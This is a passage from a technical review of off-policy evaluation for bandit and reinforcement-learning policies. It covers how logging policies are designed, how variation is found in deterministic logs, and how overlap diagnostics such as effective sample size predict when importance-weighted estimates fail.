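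With eight features, the prediction doubles at each step. Over 13 steps, an error of 0.001 in the estimated final reward becomes an error of about 8 in the target's value, although the true value is either 0 or 1. Telling 0 from 1 takes on the order of 4^13 records, or 67 million. Covering the features evenly therefore does not make up for states missing from the log.

Wang and colleagues give two conditions that prevent this growth. One is that the log's states and actions are close enough to those the target would produce. The other is Bellman completeness, which requires that backing up any function the model can represent gives a function it can also represent. Completeness is difficult to guarantee. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that adding a single function to the model's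 options can destroy it. A more flexible model is therefore not always safer.

Foster and colleagues also show that good coverage of states and actions is not enough without such a condition. In their construction, the log covers everything that any policy can reach, and the analyst has only two candidate value functions, which include the true value function of every policy. Any method still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The difficulty comes from states in the log that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations. Their main theorem concerns learning a good policy, but they note that the argument extends to evaluation.

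More recent work looks for weaker conditions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that completeness is not needed if the log has good coverage and records whole trajectories instead of separate steps, and the values of all policies are linear. Linearity for the target alone would not be enough, since *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) cites an exponential lower bound for that case. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) removes the completeness requirement by weighting the regression, but its proof still uses a coverage condition. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) proves calibration guarantees without completeness, although one of its accuracy bounds includes a measure of how badly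 completeness fails.

These lower bounds describe worst cases, and fitted Q evaluation often does well in experiments. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments. Fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the best method in 23.7% of the conditions. A hybrid that combined it with importance weighting did so in 30.0%, the highest share of any method. In Enduro, a racing game with up to 1,000 steps, none of the model-based or value-based methods convincingly beat the plain average of the logged rewards.

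The mismatch between the policies could matter more than the length of the horizon. In one comparison, a longer horizon made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the mismatch made them about 100 times less accurate. Voloshin and colleagues kept every policy stochastic and ensured that the log supported all the target's actions, so their results do not show how fitted Q evaluation performs when a deterministic target takes actions that the log lacks.

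## Getting randomness into the log, or finding it there

A company that controls its logging policy can take action D occasionally and record the reward, rather than rely on a reward model's estimate. If it has only an old log in which software always made the same choice, the analyst has to look for other sources of variation, such as a change of system or user behaviour.

### Planned exploration

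An epsilon-greedy or softmax logging policy gives every action a positive propensity in every situation, so IPS is unbiased for any target policy, though its variance can be huge. Exploring this way keeps the original target, whereas softening the target leaves the log unchanged but alters the policy being evaluated. However, exploration only helps with records the company has yet to collect.

Suppose the company wants an effective sample size of 400 for "always D". It needs 400 / 0.02 = 20,000 records if the propensity of D is 0.02, and 2,000 if it is 0.2. Either way, the log will contain about 400 records of D. If the company would otherwise have taken C, which earns 0.1 more, it gives up about 40 rewards at either rate. Exploring less therefore makes the company wait longer for the answer without reducing the reward it gives up.

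Random exploration also gives up reward by trying actions that the target never takes. In the chatbot example, with 20 actions and ε = 0.1, each action other than the preferred one has a propensity of 0.005. Reaching an effective sample size of 400 for one of them takes 80,000 conversations, of which about 7,600 contain a non-preferred action and only 400 contain the target's action. That is wasteful if the team already knows its target, but if it doesn't, the same log works equally well for evaluating a policy that always takes any one of the other 18 non-preferred actions.

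The reward lost through softmax logging depends heavily on the temperature. The next table shows this loss relative to "always C", with the true mean rewards of A, B, C and D as the softmax scores.

| Temperature | Propensity of D | Records for an effective sample size of 400 | Reward lost per 1,000 decisions | Total reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.235 | 1,700 | 76 | 129 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 3,800 | 24 | 91 |
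| 0.02 | 0.0066 | 60,000 | 1.3 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 0.000045 | 8.8 million | 0.009 | 80 |

At a temperature of 0.01 the log supports every action, but the company would need 8.8 million renewals, more than it could ever collect. The number of records needed also depends on the scores. If the system wrongly scores D at 0.3 instead of 0.5, at a temperature of 0.05 the company needs about 187,000 records instead of 3,800. Softmax logging least often tries the actions that the current model scores lowest, and a new model may well score those actions differently. Epsilon-greedy logging does not have this weakness, because its random choices ignore the scores.

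### Designing the logging policy

Douglas and colleagues look for the logging policy whose propensities minimise the mean squared error of the IPS estimate when rewards are 0 or 1. The best propensities depend on what the logging team knows before it starts. For anything the team doesn't know, the researchers guard against the worst case.

| What the team knows | Best logging policy for IPS |
|---|---|
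| Neither the target nor the rewards | Every action equally often |
| The rewards only | Every action, with more probability on those with higher rewards |
| The target only | The target itself |
| Both | Probabilities proportional to π(a \| x) × √μ(x, a) |

The square root in the last row comes from the variance formula. Each action contributes π² μ / π_b to the variance, and the sum of these terms is smallest when π_b is proportional to π√μ. In one of the paper's examples, a good action earns 0.9, a bad one earns 0.1, and the target takes the good one only 10% of the time. The best logging policy takes it 25% of the time, so it earns more during data collection and gives a more precise estimate than running the target would.

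However, the extra weight on good actions depends on how the analyst codes the rewards. If a success counts as 0 and a failure as −1, the average squared reward is the failure rate, and the same calculation gives the good action a probability of only 4%. With a doubly robust estimator and an accurate reward model, the variance of the reward replaces its average square in the calculation. The variance is 0.09 for both actions, so the best logging policy is the target itself. Douglas and colleagues leave other estimators to future work, and a team that plans to use one shouldn't copy the square-root rule.

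For a deterministic target, the rule puts all the probability on the target's action, so a team with one deterministic candidate should run it, if that is safe. Off-policy evaluation is more useful when the team has several candidates or doesn't yet know which it will evaluate. For this case, Douglas and colleagues replace π(a | x) in the rule with the square root of the average of π(a | x)² over the possible targets. Suppose the team expects to evaluate "always C" with probability 0.9 and "always D" with probability 0.1. The rule gives D about 23% of the log, more than twice its chance of being needed, because an estimate from very few records would be poor.

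Douglas and colleagues describe the central difficulty as a trade-off between reward and coverage. Logging mostly high-reward actions reduces the variance that those rewards cause, but leaves fewer records of the other actions the target may take. If the target also favours high-reward actions, the two aims largely coincide. In one simulation with 10,000 items, the target chose evenly among the ten best. Logging evenly from the ten items with the highest estimated rewards gave estimates as accurate with 1,000 records as logging uniformly from all items did with 100,000.

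They also compared simple families of logging policies on a catalogue of 100,000 items, where the target chose evenly among its 200 top-ranked items. A top-k policy chooses evenly among the k items with the highest predicted rewards and never shows the rest. The best top-k policy had a mean squared error about 50 times lower than the best softmax policy, with both 1,000 and 100,000 records. The best k was 181 for the shorter log and 249 for the longer one, where the bias from missing items matters more relative to the variance. A third family, which makes the propensity proportional to a power of the predicted reward, did almost as well as top-k and still covered every item.

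Top-k logging is riskier for a deterministic target, because if the target's one item falls outside the top k in some situation, the log has no relevant records for that situation. Douglas and colleagues therefore advise against logging too greedily when the team does not know the target in advance.

### Logs with no randomness

Many companies don't explore. Commercial translation systems, for example, usually log deterministically because exploring would mean showing users inferior translations (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017, *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*). Every recorded propensity is then 1, and the log lacks support wherever a deterministic target policy would choose a different translation.

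Searching for the best policy by IPS leads to propensity overfitting on such a log too. Lawrence and colleagues prove that with positive rewards, the highest estimate goes to a policy that repeats every logged translation, including the poor ones. Self-normalisation prevents this, but a policy can then get the highest estimate by giving some probability to a single top-rated translation and none to any logged translation with a lower rating. Adding a reward model helped in their experiments. Policies learned from deterministic logs of translated talks improved on the original system by up to 2.0 points of BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to a reference translation, compared with 2.1 points for stochastic logs. This shows that a deterministic log can be good enough for learning, but not that anyone could have estimated the size of the improvement from the log.

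### Pooling several loggers

A company that has changed its system has more variation in its records than any one version produced. Suppose a shop gave action A to 500 customers in January and action B to 500 in February. Each month's log is deterministic, but together they look like the log of a policy that chose A or B with equal probability. In general, the pooled propensity is the average over the loggers, weighted by how many records each produced:

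π_pool(a | x) = Σ_j (n_j / n) × π_j(a | x)

The analyst has to pool the two months before weighting. If the target is "always B", IPS gives 0 for January and about 0.5 for February, which average 0.25. With the pooled propensity of 0.5, each record of B has a weight of 2 and the estimate is 250 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.5, which is correct.

Pooling requires only that the loggers together cover the target's actions, not that each logger does, but it assumes that nothing except the logging policy changed. If every renewal rate was 0.1 higher in February, B would appear to beat A by 0.2 instead of 0.1. We couldn't detect this from the shop's log, since neither action appears in both months. A few records of A from February would allow a partial check, although B's rate might have changed by a different amount.

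*Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (Kato and Kaneko, 2020) studies systems that update their logging policy after each batch of records. The updates depend on earlier rewards, so the records are not independent and the usual confidence intervals need a new justification. The paper provides one for large batches and extends it to logs where some batches lack some actions, as long as each action has a positive propensity in at least one batch. The distributions of situations and rewards must stay the same throughout.

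They tested the method on data from the advertising company CyberAgent, which had run a learning system that updated every 30 minutes alongside a uniformly random policy. They used the learning system's log to estimate the random policy's value, then compared the estimate with the random policy's actual average reward. Weighting the batches by their estimated precision gave a mean squared error of 0.000045, compared with 0.083 for equal weights. On benchmark data, though, the 95% intervals from precision weighting sometimes contained the true value in fewer than 5% of trials, while those from equal weights contained it in 85% to 100%. The benchmark loggers gave every action some probability in every batch, so these tests don't measure how well pooling makes up for missing support.

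### Decisions near a threshold

Even a single deterministic rule leaves some useful variation if it depends on a threshold. A customer who scores just above the cut-off for a coupon is much like one who scores just below it, but only the first gets the coupon. Economists call comparisons of this kind regression discontinuity designs. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, turn the idea into an off-policy estimator for any number of actions. The analyst must be able to run the old rule on new inputs. The method then works as follows:

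1. For each record, draw many nearby situations at random and run the old rule on them. The share in which it chooses an action serves as an approximate propensity.
2. To compare an action with a baseline action, keep the records of either one where both have a positive approximate propensity.
3. Regress the reward on the action and the approximate propensity. This gives an estimate β(a) of how much more action a earns than the baseline.
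4. Start from the old policy's average reward and add the estimated difference wherever the target would act differently:

V(π) = V(π_b) + E_x [ Σ_a β(a) × (π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)) ]

Two assumptions replace the support condition. The mean reward of each action must not jump at the boundary, and the difference in mean reward between two actions must be the same in every situation. The second assumption is much stronger. Suppose a coupon raises spending by $5 for customers at the threshold, and its effect falls steadily to zero for those with the lowest scores. If the target gives the coupon to everyone, the average gain among the new recipients is $2.50, but the estimate is $5. The log can't show the decline because nobody below the threshold got a coupon.

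Without the assumption of constant differences, the method still estimates the effect at the boundary, which is enough to evaluate a small change in the threshold. It cannot evaluate "always D" in the running example, because the old policy never takes D and so D has no boundary.

In a simulation with 50,000 records, five actions and deterministic logging and target policies, Narita and colleagues' method had a typical error of about 0.056, compared with 0.342 for a reward model of the wrong form. The differences between actions really were constant in that simulation. They also applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered a coupon to the 80% of new customers with the highest predicted response. A simple comparison suggested that the coupon reduced spending by 17% of the average, because the rule favoured customers who were unlikely to buy. Near the threshold, the coupon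 appeared to increase spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on the width of the neighbourhood.

Mercari earns 10% of each sale, so giving out more coupons is profitable if each extra dollar of discount brings in more than $10 of purchases. The estimates ranged from $80 to $134, but only 2,758 to 9,602 of the 89,486 customers were close enough to the threshold to be useful. With the published standard errors, the usual 95% interval excludes $10 at only two of the five neighbourhood sizes. The evidence favours a slightly lower threshold but is too weak to support giving everyone a coupon.

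### Randomness in users' clicks

A ranking system can show the same list to a user every time and still get varied data, because the user may click on any item in it. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, use this when the reward follows a click, as a purchase does. Write p(a | x, π) for the probability that a user in situation x clicks on item a under policy π. Their estimator is

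V_CIPS = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a [ p(a | x_i, π) / p(a | x_i, π_b) ] × c_i(a) × r_i(a)

where c_i(a) is 1 if the user clicked on the item and 0 otherwise, and r_i(a) is the reward after the click.

In their example, the old system always shows three items in the same order, and users click them with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The new policy often puts the third item higher, which changes the probabilities to 0.55, 0.39 and 0.48. Dividing the new probabilities by the old ones gives weights of 0.69, 0.78 and 2.4. Ordinary IPS has no defined weight for five of the six possible orders, because the old system never shows them.

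The estimator is unbiased if, under the old system, users sometimes click on every item they might click on under the new one, and if the reward after a click does not depend on the rest of the list. It also needs the right click probabilities, including for lists the old system never showed to that user. A model has to supply these probabilities, and the log contains no clicks on those lists to test it against. If the reward is just the number of clicks, the expected estimate is entirely the model's prediction. The method is more convincing for purchases, because the log at least shows what people spent after clicking.

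In simulations with fully deterministic logging, the method had a lower mean squared error than three weighting methods designed for rankings, at every log size tested from 500 to 4,000 records. The default simulation ranked all six available items, so every user saw every item and the condition on clicks held automatically. In a harder test, Tanaka and colleagues used records from a video app, with ten videos and room for six in the list, and made both policies deterministic. The estimator was still the most accurate but had a noticeable bias, because users can't click on a video that the logging policy leaves out of the list.

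### Data from other domains

Another shop, hospital or country may have tried the missing action. The estimator in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* groups the place being studied with others that have similar average rewards. It pools their logs, adjusts the weights for differences in their populations, and uses a reward model to correct for differences between the places. The support condition then has to hold only for the group as a whole.

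Suppose a second shop offers D, and 70% of the customers who get it renew. For A, B and C, the second shop's renewal rates are 0.2 higher than the first shop's. If the model predicts the same gap for D, the estimate for "always D" at the first shop is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct. The model can be wrong about both shops' renewal rates as long as it is right about the gap. The assumption that it is right about the gap replaces support, and the first shop can't test it because it has no records of D. According to the paper, the assumption will probably not hold exactly in practice.

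The experiments divided the users of a video app into ten artificial domains with 100 records each. The estimator kept its low error when 80% of the actions were new to the domain of interest, and when the old policy was deterministic for about 70% of users. With only one record per action from that domain, the next best method had a mean squared error 6.8 times the estimator's. These results probably make the method look better than it is, because the domains differed in their mix of users but a given user liked a given video equally in all of them. Two hospitals, by contrast, may differ in staff, equipment and follow-up care, which patient records do not capture.

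### Earlier situations

Tamano looks for variation in the past of the same log. Suppose doctors give a drug to patients whose blood pressure is low now and never to anyone else. Among patients who had the same reading an hour ago, some have since recovered and others have got worse, so some received the drug and some did not. DOLCE, Tamano's estimator, conditions the weights on this earlier situation, x_lag:

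w = P(a | x_lag, π) / P(a | x_lag, π_b)

The rest resembles the doubly robust estimator, with a reward model that can use both the current and the earlier situation. Support has to hold only for the earlier situation, but the reward model's error must be the same in all current situations that share an earlier situation and an action.

For example, suppose half of the patients with a given earlier reading have recovered and half have got worse. Doctors treat only the second half, and the target treats everyone, so each treated patient has a weight of 2. If the model's predictions under treatment are 0.1 too high for both halves, the correction removes the error exactly. If they are too high only for the patients who got worse, the method still subtracts 0.1 from everyone's prediction, and the estimate ends up 0.05 too low. We can't tell from the log which case holds, because nobody treated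 the recovered patients.

Tamano's simulations used 1,000 records and five actions. As the share of situations without full support grew, the errors of IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator rose sharply, while DOLCE's stayed close to zero until the share was very high. The main simulations favoured DOLCE because the gaps in support were unrelated to the earlier situation and the rewards were a sum of separate effects of the current and earlier situations. In a hospital, the gaps may be related to the earlier situation, since a patient who is too well for a drug now was often too well for it an hour ago.

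Tamano also used 16,043 intensive-care stays to evaluate a stochastic rule for giving vasopressors, with adequate blood pressure one hour later as the reward. DOLCE, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator all gave 0.953, and IPS gave 0.954. The effective sample size for IPS was 85% of the stays, so the log already covered this target well and DOLCE had little to correct.

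## Checking overlap before trusting an estimate

In the intensive-care log described above, an effective sample size of 85% showed that the log covered the target policy well. An analyst can calculate the effective sample size, the average and largest importance weights, and the support divergence without looking at any rewards, because all four depend only on the logged actions, their propensities and the target policy. Each of these checks misses some failures that another detects.

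### The checks on "always B", "always C" and "always D"

The table applies the checks to the running example, with 1,000 records.

| Check | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight, usual range | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 |
| Effective sample size | about 280 | about 20 | undefined |
| Largest weight | 3.57 | 50 | 0 |
| Support divergence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of decisions where the target's action has a propensity below 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

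"Always B" passes every check. For "always C", the effective sample size and the largest weight show that the estimate will be imprecise. For "always D", the average weight and the support divergence show that the log does not cover the policy's action. The largest weight for "always D" is 0, so an analyst who checked only for extreme weights would consider it the safest of the three.

Zenati and colleagues point out that there is no precise guideline for how far the average weight can be from 1 before an analyst should reject the estimate. A fixed limit would not work well, because the average varies by chance much more for "always C" than for "always B".

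The average weight can also be too low when support is complete. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) reports it for 103 million advertising impressions from Criteo, whose system gave every possible banner a positive probability. For a policy that fills banners uniformly at random, the average weight was 0.982 for banners with one product and 0.931 for banners with two, and both 99% confidence intervals lie below 1. With three or more products, the intervals were clearly unreliable for policies far from the logging policy, probably because very rare banners account for much of the weight and few of them appear in the log. One logged banner with six products had a propensity below 10⁻¹⁵.

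An average weight far from 1 can also point to faulty records. Karampatziakis and colleagues describe a fault in Microsoft's support chatbot, which seeded its random choices with a user's ID and question. When the ID went blank in much of the data, the offline results no longer matched the live ones. Presumably, users with blank IDs who asked the same question all got the same action, while the log still recorded it as a random choice. The average weight over all questions might stay near 1, but the average for a single common question would be far from 1. The team has since added statistical tests to detect such faults.

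The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread over the records in the log, so it does not account for records missing from the log. In the "never treat" example, all the weight falls on about 295 untreated, mildly ill patients. The effective sample size of 295 out of 1,000 and the largest weight of 1.69 therefore both look excellent. In an unlimited log, the effective sample size would be only 0.02 per 1,000 patients, because a few severely ill patients would have weights of 100,000. The average weight can reveal the problem, especially when calculated separately for each group, because it is about 1 for the mildly ill and 0 for the severely ill.

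The largest weight shows how much an estimate can depend on one record. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019), which also used Criteo's data, reports estimates for a uniformly random policy of 44.7 ± 2.1 on the test records and 52.6 ± 18.7 on the training records. The difference came from a single training record with a weight of 49,000. The narrower interval is not more trustworthy, because the test records may have missed the rare cases that affect the estimate most.

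Measuring support divergence directly requires the probabilities of all the actions. With two actions, the recorded propensity is enough because the two probabilities add up to 1. Li calculates the share of decisions where the target's action has a propensity below 0.05, but this share does not distinguish C from D. If the propensities come from a fitted softmax model, the analyst cannot separate the two cases, because such a model never gives a probability of exactly 0.

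These figures don't show which people the estimate depends on. To find out, Matsson and Johansson modelled the doctors' choices by comparing each sepsis patient with ten real patient histories, which a clinician can read. One history represents fairly healthy patients whom doctors usually leave untreated, but to whom the AI Clinician policy would give fluids. The few such patients who did receive fluids have high weights, so the policy's estimate depends heavily on them. The readable model predicted 57% of the doctors' choices, compared with 62% for an unrestricted neural network. Matsson and Johansson also stress that the weights cannot reveal situations without overlap, because the log has almost no records of doctors taking the target's action in them. The analyst has to find these situations by checking how often doctors take the target's action with each type of patient.

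### Smoothed weights

An analyst can raise the effective sample size without learning anything about the target. In the running example, setting every weight to 1 gives an effective sample size of 1,000 for any target, but the estimate is then always the logging policy's value, 0.432.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) faced a milder version of this problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, when they compared five language-model policies using logged responses to 4,961 prompts. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but IPS with the smoothed weights ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. Generating new responses from each policy and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge gave the correct order 94% of the time.

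They explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error of importance-weighted estimates. Choose any set of situations and actions, and let α be the share of the target's decisions that fall in it and β the share of the logging policy's. If the rewards in the set have a standard deviation of at least σ, then

standard error ≥ σ × α / √(β × n)

A further factor raises the limit if the two policies behave differently within the set. For "always C", if the set contains only action C, α is 1, β is 0.02 and σ is 0.49, so the limit is 0.11 with 1,000 records. Self-normalised IPS reaches this limit.

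Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking β directly. They take a set that covers 90% of the target's responses and measure the share of logged responses that fall in it. They advise against relying on the log if this share is below 70%, a limit they chose for detecting differences of about 0.02 with about 5,000 records. In their data, the share was 19% to 49% for policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy.

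### How large should the effective sample size be?

Common rules of thumb for the minimum effective sample size differ by a factor of ten. Zenati and colleagues follow the statistician Art Owen in rejecting an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the log. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates treatment policies for stroke, cites 10% as a common recommendation. "Always B" meets both thresholds, while "always C", at 2%, meets only the 1% threshold.

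Zenati and colleagues tested the 1% rule in a simulation with continuous actions, combined with a significance test for whether a policy beats the logging policy. They tried 2,000 policies close to the logging policy and 2,000 close to the best one. With self-normalised IPS, the procedure wrongly rejected ten of the policies near the logging policy and wrongly approved none. Of those near the best policy, it wrongly rejected one and wrongly approved six. For policies far from the logging policy, the significance test alone did not keep false approvals rare. The simulation was simple and the propensities were known, so the rule may do worse on hospital records.

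An effective sample size of two per cent of the log is 20 for a log of 1,000 records, but 20,000 for a log of a million. It makes more sense to base the required effective sample size on the precision that the decision requires than on a percentage of the log. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard error of self-normalised IPS is usually no more than about 0.5 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. A standard error of 0.02 therefore requires an effective sample size of up to about 625, however long the log is.

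Medical studies often fall far short of any of these limits. In the stroke study, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. Pei and colleagues report effective sample sizes between 1.0 and 2.1 out of 500 patients for several sepsis policies, even after capping the weight of each step at 20. For one of these policies, a single patient had 499.9 of the total weight of 500. They argue that such figures are not a reliability threshold for their doubly robust estimator, because its model of future rewards is trained on a different, larger sample. That is a fair point about the model, but one or two effective patients are too few to check whether the model is right, so the estimate is little more than the model's prediction.

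### Li's benchmark

In August 2026, Li published a benchmark that tests these checks on deterministic policies with a fixed budget. Each target ranks people by how much a treatment should help them and treats the top k, where k ranges from 10% to 100%. Li used five datasets:

- a simulated population of 7,000
- IHDP, which combines real data on 672 children with simulated outcomes
- Jobs, which covers 578 people in a study of job training
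- Hillstrom and Lenta, two marketing trials with up to 50,000 customers each

Li also made the logs artificially. The logging policy treats a person with probability

π_b(treat | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x) / τ))

where s(x) is a score with an average of 0. This is a softmax policy over two actions. For the trials, Li kept a random subset of participants whose treatments follow this formula, together with their real outcomes. No propensity could fall below 0.02, which caps the weights at 50 and rules out unsupported actions. The benchmark therefore covers problems like that of "always C" but not that of "always D".

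Li compared the direct method, IPS, self-normalised IPS, the doubly robust estimator and two hybrids. One hybrid, Switch-DR, drops the doubly robust correction for records with large weights. The other, mIPS, mixes the propensities with a uniform distribution. The hybrids made little difference with weights capped at 50. Switch-DR gave exactly the doubly robust estimate in 96.6% of cells. Each cell is one combination of dataset, policy, budget and temperature, run with ten random seeds. The table gives median errors relative to the target's value, averaged over datasets.

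| Estimator | True value known exactly | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Doubly robust | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| IPS | 0.057 | 0.040 |

Where the true values are known, IPS has about twice the error of the direct method. The trial results can't be used to rank the estimators, because the values treated as true there are estimates. When Li calculated those values from separate participants, every estimator's error rose by 48% to 114%, and the direct method went from best on none of the three trials to best on all three.

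A further test used records of 11,400 pairs of twins, treating the heavier twin's survival as the outcome with treatment and the lighter twin's as the outcome without it. Both outcomes were observed, although in different people. The error of IPS was only 1.6% of the target's value, but the best and worst policies differed by only about two percentage points. The error was 62% of that difference, compared with 13% for the direct method and the doubly robust estimator.

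### Why the logging temperature is not enough

One might expect a logging policy with a low temperature to give poor overlap, since it is close to deterministic. Li proves that for a deterministic target this depends on which actions the logging policy favours. Let c be the share of people for whom the two policies favour the same action as the temperature approaches 0, and let ε be the lowest allowed propensity. In a large log, the effective sample size as a fraction of the log then approaches

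1 / [ c / (1 − ε) + (1 − c) / ε ]

The formula follows from averaging 1/propensity, as with single decisions. The target's action has propensity 1 − ε where the policies agree and ε where they disagree.

Suppose the target treats the 10% of people with the highest scores, while the logging policy uses the same scores but favours treatment for everyone above the average. At a very low temperature, the policies agree on the top 10% and the bottom 50%, so c is 0.6. The logging policy withholds treatment from the 40% in between only 2% of the time, so the effective sample size falls to about 5% of the log, even though both policies rank people identically. If the logging policy's threshold is also at the top 10%, c is 1 and the effective sample size rises to 98%. At a temperature of 0.05, Li measured median effective sample sizes of 6.1% and 96% in these two cases.

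In the running example, lowering the temperature of a softmax logging policy would likewise make the log better for evaluating "always C" if C had the highest score, and much worse if A did.

Li then varied the score behind the logging policy while keeping the targets fixed. The next table shows the results at temperature 0.5, the sharpest in this experiment. IPS fails in a cell if its median error over the ten seeds exceeds 10% of the true or reference value.

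| Score behind the logging policy | Median effective sample size, fraction of log | Median largest weight | Cells where IPS fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own score | 0.56 | 4.0 | 8.3% |
| Another learned model's score | 0.42 | 16.2 | 13.3% |
| An unrelated score | 0.19 | 50.0 | 31.7% |

With the target's own score, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 5 lowered the median effective sample size only from 0.56 to 0.52. Most of the remaining failures in that row come from the mismatch between the average score and the target's cut-off. When Li moved the logging policy's threshold to that cut-off, the failure rates became 0%, 1.7% and 26.7%.

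### Predicting failure

The effective sample size predicted IPS failures with an AUC of 0.85 over all 540 cells of this experiment. This means that a randomly chosen failing cell has a lower effective sample size than a randomly chosen sound one 85% of the time. Using the number of effective records instead of the fraction made almost no difference.

Li turned this into a warning rule that flags a cell if the effective sample size is below 36% of the log or if more than 2% of the target's actions have propensities below 0.05. On new simulated outcomes for the IHDP children, IPS failed in 52% of the flagged cells and 7% of the others. In a larger set based on Hillstrom customers, no cell had an error above 10%, so any warning from the same rule would have been a false alarm about a failure of that size. The cut-offs did not carry over to new data, although the ranking of risks did.

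The confidence intervals were also less reliable where overlap was poor. In the cases for which Li knew the true values, the 95% intervals for IPS contained them 96% of the time overall, but only 89% of the time with an unrelated score and a temperature of 0.5.

Within a single log, the effective sample size was a poor guide to error. Li compared 12 combinations of policy and budget on each of 450 logs. The median correlation between effective sample size and error was only −0.11, and the correlation had the expected negative sign in 58% of the logs. It was stronger, at −0.30, at the lowest temperature, where the targets' overlap differed more. In the running example, the effective sample sizes of "always B" and "always C" differ by a factor of 14 on the same log, which is large enough to be informative. Li's results suggest that small differences between candidates mean little. The check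 is more useful for deciding which log to collect, or whether to use importance weighting at all.

### When the propensities are unknown

These results assume that the analyst knows the propensities exactly. Li repeated the experiment with estimated propensities, fitting each model on one part of the log and applying it to the rest. The models were a flexible ensemble of decision trees, logistic regression, and, simplest of all, one that used the overall treatment rate as everyone's propensity.

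| Propensities | Cells where IPS fails | Mean error, IPS | Mean error, doubly robust | AUC of effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.3% | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0.85 |
| Tree ensemble | 62.8% | 0.349 | 0.042 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 46.3% | 0.137 | 0.036 | 0.54 |
| Overall treatment rate | 37.2% | 0.219 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

No other change in the benchmark harmed IPS as much. IPS divides by the propensity, so a small error in a low propensity has a large effect. If an analyst estimates C's propensity as 0.01 instead of 0.02, the estimate for "always C" doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. The same absolute error for B, 0.27 instead of 0.28, changes the estimate by only 4%. The tree ensemble harmed IPS the most because it produced some very low propensities and therefore large weights.

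The doubly robust estimate barely changed, because the estimator applies the weights only to the reward model's errors. Suppose the analyst estimates B's propensity as 0.20. IPS then gives 140 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.7 instead of 0.5. If the reward model correctly predicts 0.5, its errors average 0, so multiplying them by the wrong weight leaves the doubly robust estimate at 0.5. The analyst can detect the mistake because the average weight is now 1.4, when it should be close to 1.

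An AUC of 0.05 means the check ranked the cells almost in reverse, so those that looked safest were usually the worst. For a deterministic target, the effective sample size as a fraction of the log is the share of matching records multiplied by a measure of how equal their weights are. If every record gets the same estimated propensity, the weights are nearly equal and the fraction is roughly the share of matching records. That share is highest where a sharp logging policy often agrees with the target, which is also where a constant propensity is most wrong.

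For example, suppose the target policy treats half of the people, and the logging policy takes the target's action 95% of the time for everyone. The overall treatment rate is 0.5. An analyst who uses that rate as everyone's propensity gives each matching record a weight of 2 instead of the correct 1.05. The estimate is then 90% too high, although the computed effective sample size is 95% of the log. If the logging policy instead assigns treatment by a fair coin toss, the weight of 2 is correct and the estimate is sound, but the effective sample size is only 50% of the log. The analyst can detect the error from the average weight, which is 1.9 in the first case and 1 in the second.

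Li describes the failure rates of 37% to 63% as a hard case. The logging policies depended on fitted scores that were difficult to recover, and even the best estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true propensities. Estimated propensities can also be better than exact ones. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating propensities from the same records used for the evaluation often reduced the error. In the earlier log with 294 records of B, for example, replacing the exact propensity of 0.28 with the observed share, 0.294, lowers the IPS estimate from 0.525 to the correct 0.5, just as self-normalising does. Li's models could not make this correction because they estimated each propensity from other records. The correction also requires a model that describes the logging policy well, which is easy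 with one situation and four actions but hard with thousands of patients.

In hospital data, the model should at least be well calibrated, so that doctors choose an action about 20% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.2. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that neural networks could be badly calibrated on medical records. A simple method that looks up what doctors did for the most similar patients was better calibrated and could give better estimates. In Matsson and Johansson's sepsis data, however, more flexible models were better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.0041 for a neural network and 0.0112 for logistic regression, so the analyst has to measure calibration on the data at hand. Even modest errors multiply over a sequence. If every propensity is 10% too low, a patient who matches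 the target for 13 steps gets almost four times the correct weight.

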